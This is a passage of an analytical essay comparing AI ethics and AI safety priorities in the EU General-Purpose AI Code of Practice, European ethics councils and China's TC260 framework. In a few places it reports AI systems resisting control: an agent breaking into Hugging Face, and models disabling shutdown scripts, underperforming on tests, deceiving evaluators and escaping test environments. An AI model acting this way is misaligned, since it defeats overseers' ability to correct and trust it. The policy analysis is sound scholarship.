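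The fullest reply to the chairs is *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The signatories included the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights organisation 5Rights. They worried that if a company didn't select discrimination as a risk, outside assessors would not have to examine it either. The company could then tell the firms building on its model that it had no information to share, leaving those firms to find the problem themselves.

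The signatories also answered the chairs' reasons one by one:

- To the argument that rights risks arise mainly in finished systems, they replied that the risks also depend on how a company trains and adjusts the model. The Act requires the company to deal with systemic risks throughout, whatever duties other firms have.
- The chairs had wanted to make compliance easy by building on frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to address human rights meaningfully, and that Google's and Meta's omitted bias.
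- Against the narrow reading of systemic risk, they cited a letter of 25 March from the politicians who had negotiated the Act, including members of the European Parliament and the Spanish presidency. The negotiators held that the definition needed no further narrowing by severity.

The rights campaigners also quoted the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which describes biased outputs as an established harm and refers to new evidence of subtle discrimination. Roytburg and Miller criticise the same report for neglecting bias, so it was an odd source for the campaigners to cite. But the quotation was useful to them because it showed that a prominent safety document treated discrimination as a risk of general-purpose AI.

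Two details in the drafts make the chairs' position harder to defend. In December 2024, the considerations behind their list already included specificity to high-impact capabilities, yet they still listed large-scale illegal discrimination, and the law hadn't changed by March. They also kept harmful manipulation on the compulsory list although the Act already bans some manipulative systems, so coverage elsewhere in the law can't have been enough to exclude a risk.

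The rights groups seem to have had the better legal case. The Act allowed the chairs to require providers to assess the risk of discrimination, and its definition of systemic risk did not oblige the chairs to drop that requirement. The chairs' argument about existing laws was stronger on whether dropping it was a sensible choice of priorities.

Some critics left the negotiations, including Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, which withdrew on 2 April 2025. According to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*, the group complained that the Code did not safeguard the right to information and that the technology industry had overwhelming influence. It was mainly concerned about deepfakes and disinformation, not specifically discrimination.

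Others stayed and were on reasonably good terms with the chairs. In *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), the consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the chairs' openness and thanked them for a workshop with civil society. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs planned more such workshops after the third draft.

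### Industry pressure as another explanation

Many of the people who objected attributed this to the influence of technology companies rather than to a victory of AI safety over AI ethics. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules. The signatories of the letter to Virkkunen feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shrink the Code so that more companies would sign. Eunews (2025) reported that the four majority groups in the European Parliament were also worried about rules being watered down to benefit technology giants.

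This explanation fits well with the fact that companies had already promised to examine weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Keeping those risks compulsory added comparatively little to their work, while assessing discrimination would have meant new work. But AI safety may also have had an influence, because the company frameworks already reflected that field's priorities. ALLAI, an organisation that took part in the drafting, complains in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) that emerging best practice in AI safety and security often omits the health, safety and fundamental rights concerns that the Act emphasises.

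The rights groups wanted the chairs to add the risks that concerned them to the list, but did not ask them to remove loss of control or any other risk. This disagreement was much milder than the quarrel of 2023.

### What the final Code requires

The Commission had planned to publish the Code on 2 May 2025 and missed the date by more than two months. In the final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, changed the procedure in a way that went some way towards meeting the objections. In the third draft, companies promised to "select" systemic risks. They now have to identify them through a fixed series of steps:

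1. The company lists the risks that could come from its model and could be systemic, using what it knows about the model, similar models and past incidents.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of those risks and decides which are systemic.
3. It adds the four compulsory risks, whatever it decided in the second step.
4. It develops scenarios for every risk it has identified, analyses them and judges whether the danger is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and starts again.

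The company has to complete all this before it puts the model on the market. If it finds a systemic risk of discrimination, it has to analyse that risk in the same way as the risk of a cyberattack. But it can decide early on that discrimination isn't a systemic risk for its model, whereas it can never rule out cyberattacks this way. The drafters also wanted companies to interpret the lists of risks using the Act's definition of systemic risk when in doubt, which gives rights groups an argument if a company ignores discrimination altogether.

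The human rights organisation WITNESS had opposed the third draft of the code. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, it called the final text more balanced than the drafts, but still thought the private sector's interests had come before stronger protection for rights.

### Enforcement for models, delays for high-risk systems

The chairs argued, in part, that the Act's rules for AI systems would deal with discrimination. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of those rules through the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new timetable.

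| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models; labelling of chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The AI Office can therefore act against the maker of a general-purpose model 16 months before the main high-risk rules apply in December 2027. The duty to assess the effect on fundamental rights starts at the same time, and in November 2026 the Commission was still asking for comments on a draft template. The delay, which the chairs could hardly have foreseen in March 2025, leaves discrimination less well covered than they had assumed, although data protection law still applies in the meantime.

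The chairs' reliance on other laws has worked better for sexual images. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, after manipulated explicit images and possible child abuse material from its Grok tool appeared on the platform. The Omnibus then added the ban. Both steps relied on rules outside the Code, as the chairs had proposed, although the investigation began only after the images had spread.

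In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, experts described the break-in as an example of both loss of control and cyberattack, which are two of the compulsory risks. The incident made the safety side's priorities look much less speculative, but it had no bearing on whether discrimination should also be a compulsory risk.

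When enforcement began, the Commission said that makers of the most advanced models must address threats to fundamental rights as well as the four compulsory risks. Its actions so far have been narrower. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and the other, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data.

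By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent safety incidents. Urgency and a shortage of staff may both explain this order of work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With so few people, a longer list of compulsory risks would have meant less attention for each.

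### Joint letters by rights and safety groups

Two of the sixteen signatories of the March 2025 letter to Virkkunen, The Future Society and Pour Demain, campaign on severe risks from advanced AI. They joined rights groups in opposing a draft that gave priority to those risks. If the two fields in Brussels had been rival camps, one would have expected these two organisations to defend the chairs. However, they can't speak for every safety group in the city.

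Later letters were about enforcement. In July 2026, while Donald Trump's administration was criticising the EU's digital rules, researchers and civil society organisations urged Virkkunen and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that they wanted to make the point before the first decisions. She thought regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

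In November The Future Society and Pour Demain wrote another letter, this time with CeSIA, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. It was addressed to the European Council, which brings together the heads of the EU's governments. According to Uuk's summary, they asked, among other things, for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, up to fines and the removal of models from the market, and for more capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. Their main examples were dangerous cyber capabilities and loss-of-control incidents, which made this letter much closer to the usual agenda of AI safety than the 2025 letter.

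All three letters concerned general-purpose models, so they don't show whether the alliance extended to the Omnibus, which delayed the high-risk rules and where rights groups had more to lose. Contact between the two sides has continued inside the Act's institutions. In November 2026, members of the Advisory Forum, which represents commercial and non-commercial interests, elected Lazaro Cabrera as one of its two chairs. At the same meeting, the leaders of the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that supports the AI Office's enforcement, discussed how the two bodies could work together.

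## European ethics councils and technology assessment offices

Many European governments and parliaments have permanent advisers on new technology, unlike the Commission's expert group, which had a few specific documents to write. National ethics councils give opinions on moral questions raised by science, and technology assessment offices advise parliaments and governments on how technology affects society. Neither grew out of AI ethics or AI safety. Their reports cover discrimination, democracy and misuse together, but give very little space to loss of control and human extinction. Several appear to bridge the division between ethics and safety mainly because they leave those two subjects out.

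### Who appoints the advisers and who asks the questions

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, nominates half the members of the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), and the government nominates the rest. The members named in the council's press release *Öffentliche Anhörung* (2026) include physicians, lawyers, philosophers and four people with doctorates in theology, one of them a military bishop.

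France has a committee for the life sciences and health, the CCNE. A decree of May 2024 created a separate committee for digital ethics, the CCNEN, which replaced a pilot committee, the CNPEN (CCNE, 2026). The EU has the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. Commission president Jacques Delors established it in 1991, and its 11 members report to the Commission's president and the other commissioners, according to EU Reporter's *European Group on Ethics publishes opinion on how a just green transition* (2026).

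In France, members of parliament do technology assessment themselves, through a joint office of deputies and senators called OPECST. In Germany, researchers do it for the Bundestag at an office called the TAB. The Dutch equivalent, the Rathenau Instituut, also writes for policymakers and politicians.

Politicians usually set the questions these councils and offices answer. The president of the Bundestag asked the German Ethics Council in October 2020 for an opinion on the relationship between humans and machines. France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, requested the opinion described in CNPEN's *Generative artificial intelligence systems*, and the Dutch interior ministry requested the Rathenau Instituut's *Rathenau Scan* (2024), also on generative AI. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked the European Group on Ethics about democracy in the digital age. The group gave its answer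 to one of her vice-presidents, according to IDnext's *Commission’s Ethics Group stresses need and ways to deepen democracy*.

The reports have a guaranteed audience, but nobody has to follow them. According to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2024), TAB published a paper on ChatGPT on 21 April 2023, and five days later a Bundestag committee used it as the basis for a public session with invited experts. In 2023, TAB staff completed eight projects and presented results to committees six times.

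The founders of a grant-funded institute often start with a problem they consider neglected, find a funder who agrees, and then have to get the grant renewed. Standing public bodies have less reason to make one danger look bigger than another. But they depend on politicians for many of their questions, so they may never examine a danger that politicians regard as fanciful.

### Superintelligence in *Mensch und Maschine*

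The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) published its opinion *Mensch und Maschine*, about 400 pages long, on 20 March 2023, the same month as the open letter calling for a pause. The council mainly asked whether AI expands or diminishes people's ability to determine their own actions. It examined this in medicine, schools, public communication and public administration, then identified ten themes common to all four.

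One theme is discrimination. The council described how software for predicting crime can reinforce its own errors. If the software marks a district as high-risk because of past offences, police check people there more often and so record more offences. Crimes elsewhere go unnoticed, so the next set of data makes the district look even worse. The council wanted well-equipped supervisory bodies and stricter requirements for systems that interfere deeply in people's lives or are hard to avoid.

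Another theme is misuse, including by criminals and terrorists. The council gave the example of police in Singapore, who had used a COVID-19 contact-tracing app in their investigations. It recommended that developers of technologies with large effects consider possible misuse from the start of planning. Surveillance and the loss of human skills have their own sections.

In one sentence on page 117, the council associated artificial general intelligence and superintelligence with transhumanism and said they would play no role in the rest of the text. A footnote explains the "singularity" as a possible point after which AI surpasses human intelligence in every respect and continues to develop without control. AI safety researchers fear something similar, but the council did not explain there why it left the subject out.

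The council did discuss "strong AI" at length, defining it as AI with mental states, insight and emotions. It doubted that machines could ever achieve this because, in its view, human reason depends on having a body and living among other people. On this view, a machine could imitate understanding perfectly without having it.

These arguments may be correct, but advanced AI could still be unsafe, because people could lose control of a system that feels and understands nothing. The council also argued that machines have no intentions, so moral responsibility always stays with the people behind them. That keeps companies from blaming their machines, but it doesn't help if those people can no longer control the machine.

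The council came closest to discussing catastrophic risk when it wrote about infrastructure. Power grids and other essential services increasingly depend on the internet, so a technical failure or cyberattack can spread much further than it once could. AI makes this worse because errors and attacks are harder to detect in systems that nobody fully understands. The council warned that severe economic crises and even a collapse of state order were "not impossible", and called for plans for digital blackouts. A safety researcher would recognise much of this, but in the council's scenarios society breaks down because it depends on fragile technology, not because an AI system resists correction.

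Probably few people outside the German-speaking countries have read these passages. The page for the German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) has only the summary and recommendations in English, with the full report to follow "in due course".

### Reports on generative AI

The council finished its opinion only four months after the release of ChatGPT. Other bodies wrote specifically about generative AI, most of them after the public had begun debating whether AI could cause human extinction.

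The TAB was among the first of these bodies to study language models. Albrecht (2023), in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung*, examined how the models work, what people might use them for and what the effects could be. When the TAB presented his paper, the social risks it mentioned were unreliable information, misuse, inequality and discrimination. The aim was to give parliament questions for debate, which suits an office that serves every party.

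The French pilot committee, CNPEN, adopted its opinion *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* on 30 June 2023, a month after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The chapter on ethical issues begins with the models' relation to truth, then covers manipulation for which nobody takes responsibility, the need to maintain distinctions, and people's habit of seeing human qualities in machines. These subjects concern effects on the user. The next heading, "emergent behaviours", is closer to AI safety because it concerns abilities that developers did not plan, though such abilities may be harmless.

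The Rathenau Instituut considered a wider range of issues. In *Generative AI* (2024), it asked whose jobs would change, how to protect creative workers and what to do about the environmental impact. It also worried that a few technology companies were becoming too powerful for democratic control. The institute's article *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use* adds the risks of discrimination, insecurity and threats to intellectual property, and warns that current and planned policies, including the EU's AI Act, might not be enough.

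OPECST was more openly dismissive of the alarming scenarios. Its report *ChatGPT, et après ?* (2024), written by a deputy and two senators, opens with a parody of *The Communist Manifesto* in which the spectre of AI haunts the world and feeds "irrational anxieties" as well as excessive expectations. According to OPECST's minutes (2024), the governing bodies of both chambers had requested the report, which is rare.

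Even so, OPECST had devoted nine pages to whether AI is a threat in December 2023 (OPECST 2023). It treated the question as one of four scientific controversies, which also included pesticides and carbon storage. By treating the danger of AI as a controversy, OPECST conceded that informed people disagree about it, which is hard to reconcile with calling the anxieties irrational a year later.

Some technology assessors have checked popular fears against evidence. The German chapter of EPTA's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Demokratie?* (2024), a report by the European network of parliamentary offices, notes that the use of AI in election campaigns had attracted much public attention but that there were only a few examples of it. ÖAW-ITA's *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a six-page brief for the Austrian parliament, distinguishes old dreams and fears about AI's powers from "very concrete"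 worries about democratic societies. The brief seems to take the worries about democracy more seriously, though the German chapter suggests that they needed testing too.

### Weighing both dangers or leaving one out

A council or office can unite AI ethics and AI safety by setting out the case for catastrophic risk fairly, comparing that risk with harm that is already happening and giving reasons for its priorities. A report that ignores catastrophic risk can also appear to unite the two, because it contains no sign of a dispute. The following table compares the main reports and the latest statement from the European Group on Ethics on this point.

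| Report | Main concerns | Closest approach to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deutscher Ethikrat, March 2023 | Discrimination, surveillance, loss of skills, public debate, misuse | One sentence setting superintelligence aside; a warning about infrastructure and state collapse |
| Albrecht for the TAB, April 2023 | Unreliable information, misuse, inequality, discrimination | Not among the social risks that the TAB highlighted |
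| CNPEN, June 2023 | Truth, manipulation, seeing machines as human | A heading on emergent behaviours |
| Rathenau Instituut, 2024 | Discrimination, jobs, environment, democracy, corporate power | An introduction that reports both sides of the dispute over human survival |
| OPECST, November 2024 | Democratic control of AI | An opening remark about irrational anxieties |
| European Group on Ethics, September 2026 | Fundamental rights, democratic accountability, use of brain data | Not among its headline concerns |

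The Rathenau Instituut came closest to weighing the two sides of the dispute. Its scan begins by explaining that some experts think computers are becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival, while others find this exaggerated or point to short-term risks such as prejudice and incorrect output. This summarizes the English-language dispute fairly and neutrally, but reporting a disagreement is only the first step in weighing it, and the institute's main conclusions are about risks to work, rights and democracy.

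The German opinion is the clearest case of omission, at least on superintelligence. The omission is understandable, because the council received its question in 2020, long before politicians began discussing human extinction, and an ethics council naturally writes about ethics. An American or British council with similar members might well have written something similar, so the opinion is poor evidence that Germans think differently about AI.

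But timing can't explain the more recent choices. In November 2025 Europe's national councils met in Copenhagen and issued the National Ethics Councils Forum's *Statement on Ethical Responsibility towards a Value-Based European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), which says that efficiency and market forces alone must not guide digital technology. The two French committees followed with *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026), on devices that read brain activity, often with the help of AI. In June 2026 the Deutscher Ethikrat (2026) opposed a legal minimum age for social media. Its *Statements anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Ad-hoc-Stellungnahme* (2026) also counts AI chatbots among the products that companies design to keep people using them as long as possible.

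In September the European Group on Ethics issued its statement on combining AI with neurotechnology. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) reports that the group wanted regulators to look beyond individual devices and the privacy of brain data. Bodies with roots in medical ethics are well placed to handle these subjects. The main theme in each case is what technology does to people's minds, rights or independence, and none of the bodies made loss of control its subject.

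The German industry association Bitkom discussed future AI more openly. Its *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026) calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) plausible between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, and Germany insufficiently prepared for the economic, social and security effects. It takes its definition of AGI from the International AI Safety Report. Companies have their own reasons for wanting AI to be a national priority, so Bitkom's position isn't the same as concern about extinction. But the paper does show that AGI was a respectable enough subject in Germany for the Ethics Council to take up.

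The councils' reports are therefore weak evidence against a division in Europe. They discuss discrimination and misuse together, but they do not show whether the people who write them would welcome colleagues who fear human extinction from AI.

### Speed, caution and the lack of technical tests

These bodies can be criticized for being slow. The German council took 29 months from the request to publication. Parliamentarians have noticed this too. About a year after *ChatGPT, et après ?*, a speaker at an OPECST meeting acknowledged that some developments were arriving "faster than we imagined".

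To publish quickly, these bodies usually choose shorter formats. The TAB was commissioned to write its ChatGPT paper in early 2023 and published it by late April. The German council took eight months over its opinion on children online, and the Austrian brief was updated in November 2024. But the council's long argument about reason and responsibility could not have fit into six pages.

Another criticism is excessive caution. An evaluation committee urged the Rathenau Instituut to be "less modest" and to take a clearer position in public debate. In response, Rathenau Instituut (2024) pointed to its new scans, which summarise a technology's main social issues. The institute has been blunt about AI in research, however. According to Cursor's *Rathenau warns against irresponsible AI use in science*, it called for clear rules after a sharp rise in fake articles.

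Cautious wording can also hide disagreement. The members of the German Ethics Council could not agree on whether machines will always lack real understanding or whether this is true only of present and foreseeable systems. They recorded the disagreement in a footnote, much as the Commission's expert group had done with superintelligence. A consensus text lets people with different views sign the same recommendations, but readers may not realise how much the members disagree about the future of AI.

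None of these bodies is set up to test a dangerous model. The Rathenau Instituut relied on literature, workshops and interviews for its scan, and the German council held hearings with machine-learning researchers such as Ulrike von Luxburg and Matthias Bethge. Such methods can show how a technology works, but not whether a new model will help someone build a weapon or evade its safeguards. In *Pour une autorité française de l’IA*, the think tank Institut Montaigne calls technical evaluation indispensable and a minimum safety net where strict rules are lacking. It wanted a French authority for AI, which would be better suited to such tests than an ethics committee.

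The TAB's researchers are unsure how AI will change their work. *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a kitchen machine that might call for new recipes or even put the cook's role in question. The paper is about using AI to advise parliament, however, not about testing it for dangerous abilities. The councils can reasonably leave such testing to the EU's AI Office, which has a unit for evaluating models, but that doesn't fully excuse their silence on loss of control. An ethics council could examine the arguments about advanced AI without testing models itself, just as OPECST's members could discuss pesticides and carbon storage without running the experiments.

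## What the Chinese word 安全 covers

Unlike Europe's ethics councils, Chinese officials write about discrimination and loss of control in the same documents, usually under the heading of 安全 (*anquan*), which means both safety and security. Ethics has a separate word, 伦理 (*lunli*), which Chinese policymakers mostly use in the phrase "science and technology ethics". A Chinese speaker can contrast 伦理 with 安全 as easily as an English speaker can contrast ethics with safety, so the double meaning of 安全 can't by itself explain why China would lack a division between AI ethics and AI safety.

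### One word for two engineering problems

Using 安全 for both "safety" and "security" causes trouble for engineers. Zhao (2026) begins *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same") with the British government's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, to stress national security and criminal misuse. A Chinese translator who uses 安全 for both words will give the institute the same name before and after the change.

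Zhao, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, borrows a distinction between safety and security from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety is about a system harming its surroundings, and security is about something in the surroundings harming the system. A self-driving car has a safety problem if it misjudges a scene because its software isn't good enough, and a security problem if somebody breaks into it remotely.

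Safety and security can also interact, and Zhao thinks using one word for both does the most harm when they do. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car has a safeguard for every hazard it has identified. An attacker then bypasses the check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives objects. The claim no longer holds, even though the list of hazards may have been complete. Reviewers who read only of a "安全 problem" may check the list again and never ask how the company protects its updates. Some technical terms also become almost meaningless in translation. "Safety-security co-assurance", a method for checking both properties together, becomes something like "safety-safety co-assurance".

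Zhao proposes keeping 安全 for safety and using 安保 (*anbao*) for security. 安保 combines easily with other words and is close enough to 安全 for readers to understand, and Chinese diplomats already use it for the protection of people and projects abroad. He rejects another candidate, 安防, because it makes people think of burglar alarms and surveillance cameras.

Zhao answers three objections. The strongest, in his view, is that nobody can change established usage, since 安全 is in the names of laws, standards and university subjects. He would leave official names unchanged and have writers use 安保 in their own analysis, starting with new papers and textbooks. He also sees the established usage as a reason to hurry, because forms and databases will keep repeating the confusion. The second objection is that 安保 doesn't sound like a computing term, and he replies that "firewall" and "cloud" didn't either.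 The third is that safety and security are too intertwined to separate. He replies that doctors distinguish causes from symptoms even though those are intertwined too.

The proposal is sensible, but Zhao supports it with examples and doesn't measure how often the ambiguity leads to mistakes. He also says that Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security perfectly well and have to explain it each time from context. If they can tell those two apart without separate words, they are even more likely to be able to tell safety from ethics, which has its own word, 伦理.

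### Sicherheit, seguridad and anbo

Like 安全, German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* cover both safety and security, and both languages have a separate word for ethics. The Japanese word for safety, *anzen*, is written with the same characters as 安全, but Japanese uses the English loanword *sekyuriti* for computer security and the compound *anzen hoshō* for national security.

Korean distinguishes *anjeon* (safety) from *anbo* (national security). *Anbo* is the Korean reading of 安保, the word Zhao recommends. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an OhmyNews article on China's latest AI framework, uses *anjeon* in the framework's title and *anbo* for the "ideological security" of the state.

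English speakers don't separate safety from security as neatly as these comparisons suggest. The field called AI safety includes both misuse and loss of control, which Zhao's distinction would separate. In his sense, a model that escapes its operators and does damage is a safety problem, and a criminal manipulating a model is a security problem. American and British researchers have put both under "safety", even though English, unlike Chinese, has a separate word for each.

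The word 安全 does make it easier to combine AI safety with cybersecurity. China's main official list of AI risks comes from a standards committee whose English name is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260. The committee translates 安全 as part of "cybersecurity" in its own name and as "safety" in the title of the list, the AI Safety Governance Framework. An English-speaking government would have had to decide whether the list was about AI safety or cybersecurity, a choice that isn't necessary in Chinese.

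### Three versions of the framework

TC260 has published a new version of the framework every September since 2024. The framework isn't binding. In an interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies.

TC260, a cybersecurity committee, wrote the first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), to build agreement among governments, companies, researchers and others on the dangers of AI. It already included loss of control among those dangers. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, TC260 wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had given very similar warnings.

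The second version came out on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the main changes as principles for grading risks and a finer classification of them. Wen says that the first version concentrated on flaws in the technology and dangers in its use, while the second gave more weight to "derived" risks, including those to jobs and ethics. TC260 also added a sudden leap in intelligence to the loss-of-control scenario and introduced a principle of preventing loss of control. An expert commentary on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, connected this principle with threats to human survival. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see the second version as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

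TC260 released the third version of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped to write it under the regulator's guidance. The framework has three classes of risk: inherent in the technology, arising from its use, and derived from its effects on society. The subjects that the English-speaking camps dispute appear in the following parts of the framework.

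| Subject | Class of risk | What TC260 describes |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Inherent, under algorithms | Unfair results caused by designers' preferences or poor training data |
| Disobedient models | Inherent, under models | Taking access without permission, deceiving evaluators, refusing instructions |
| Illegal content | Inherent, under models and data | Output that follows an attack on the safeguards or unsuitable training data |
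| Robots in close contact with people | Use, under robots and other physical AI | Emotional dependence, manipulation, unclear responsibility, missing ethical rules |
| Ethical norms | Derived | Disruption of society, the environment, culture and ethics |
| Escape from human control | Derived | A possible extreme result of the same development |

TC260's arrangement doesn't follow the English-language division. It lists discrimination between unexplainable algorithms and unreliable performance, as another defect for engineers to correct. Researchers in the tradition Silva describes would find this too narrow, because they also look for the cause of discrimination in who uses a system and on whom. TC260 acknowledges that designers may build in their own preferences, deliberately or not, but this is still a fault in how the software is made.

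In the framework's introduction to derived risks, 伦理 refers to the moral norms of a society, which AI may upset, rather than to the field called "AI ethics". The same sentence includes the possibility that AI might even escape human control. Discrimination, which a reader might expect under ethics, is therefore listed among the technical faults, while loss of control, which they might expect under safety, appears next to ethics.

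Loss of control has also become less hypothetical. In a box on unexpected behaviour, TC260 refers to industry reports of models that changed or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately performed badly in tests, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. In the preface, it asks whether AI that improves itself could exceed people's ability to predict and control it. TC260 also calls for research into shared rules for "catastrophic risks" from AI, a phrase that Europe's ethics councils have mostly not used.

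Officials have also grouped these subjects together in public. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration presented five security challenges, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. She included biased training data under the first and models breaking out of their test environments under the second. She also mentioned illegal content, falling demand for traditional labour, and AI making it easier to violate research ethics in biology and genetics. Ethics again meant proper conduct, here by scientists, and she treated bias as a weakness of the technology.

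These lists are good evidence that Chinese officials don't treat the two sets of concerns as incompatible. They are much weaker evidence about whether people divide into camps because, as with the European guidelines, people can sign the same list without agreeing on which entry matters most.

### Loss of control as a medium-to-low priority

In late 2025 a major think tank affiliated with the Chinese state published a comprehensive report on AI safety. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research group Concordia AI, the think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence could lead to a loss of control, but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. The think tank also tested AI models that write code and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

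The ranking is reasonable if priorities should follow what is likely in the next few years. Many people in AI safety would reject that premise because they also weigh how large a disaster would be, as the EU's expert group did in its draft. An American ethics researcher might agree with the think tank's conclusion but would probably put discrimination or labour first. The think tank's tests of coding models suggest that it was at least as concerned with cyberattacks, which belong to AI safety in the English sense. Its position is therefore hard to assign to either camp.

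The ranking may be out of date after the incidents of 2026. In September of that year, Wang placed models' loss of control second among her five challenges and referred to recent cases at several technology companies. The Straits Times reports that in July Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Neither statement expresses a fear of extinction. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable, with standards, regulation and state oversight to contain the risks. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on what the risks are but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

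Chinese law has moved more cautiously than the framework. AI Safety in China called the 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mainly a policy signal that repeated the country's commitment to both AI development and safety. The amendment created no new binding duties for developers and didn't address specific dangers such as cyberattacks that use AI. Lawmakers were adding AI provisions to existing laws and had not passed a separate AI law, so China has no equivalent of the EU's choice between rules for systems and rules for models.

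Officials also combine ethics and safety when they describe policy in general. In September 2026 the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun listed ethics alongside laws, policies and other rules as ways of preventing misuse and keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Guo thus presented ethics as a means to safety, which leaves little for an ethics camp and a safety camp to disagree about. AI ethics researchers in America would be unlikely to accept that order, since many of them regard justice as a goal in itself.

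### When censorship counts as safety

安全 is broad enough to cover the security of the government as well. One criticism is that it includes the political security of the Communist Party, so a model counts as unsafe if it tells users something the Party has forbidden, and censoring the model counts as a safety measure.

The framework supports much of this criticism. TC260 warns that attackers may insert malicious instructions to bypass a model's safeguards and make it produce illegal information. It also warns that false or biased training data may interfere with the "alignment" of a model's values and lead to illegal output. English-speaking safety researchers use the same terms for the same techniques. A method that stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent can also stop it from discussing a banned political subject, and what counts as illegal depends on the state. OhmyNews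 found that the list includes illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security, "cognitive warfare", and information cocoons, in which algorithms and users' own choices shut out other views.

Foreign writers draw different conclusions from this. Sheehan and Singer acknowledge the Party's "unwavering focus" on the content of information, but they still treat the worries about open-source models and loss of control as serious. OhmyNews draws a sharper contrast, arguing that the danger in America is that technology will escape human beings, while in China it is that technology will escape the order of state and society. This contrast is too simple, because the same article says that the third version includes all the catastrophic risks Americans discuss. The Chinese list also adds other items, including political control.

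TC260 also adds American export controls that cut off chips, software and services. It classifies them as an inherent risk of AI, alongside discrimination and models that don't follow instructions. Another country's trade restrictions hardly seem inherent in the technology, so the entry makes more sense if 安全 means national security. Because of the ambiguity that bothers Zhao, other governments may agree with China on "AI safety" in general and discover later that the Chinese term covers their own trade restrictions.

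Chinese officials see the political side of AI mainly as a matter of defence. Wang accused some countries of using their advantage in training data to promote their own values, and of publishing misleading tests to discredit foreign models. Western models reflect the assumptions in their training texts, and researchers who study data colonialism make a related complaint. But bias in foreign models is a poor reason to prevent Chinese citizens from reading criticism of their own government. Tse's point that experts largely agree on the risks is more persuasive for cyberattacks and runaway models than for political speech.

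Political security therefore makes it harder to treat the framework as a union of AI ethics and AI safety. People in AI ethics worry about surveillance and concentrated power, and a state that decides what every model may output has a great deal of power. Someone who considered censorship a harm of AI would struggle to argue this in TC260's terms, because by those terms a model that refuses to produce forbidden text is working safely.

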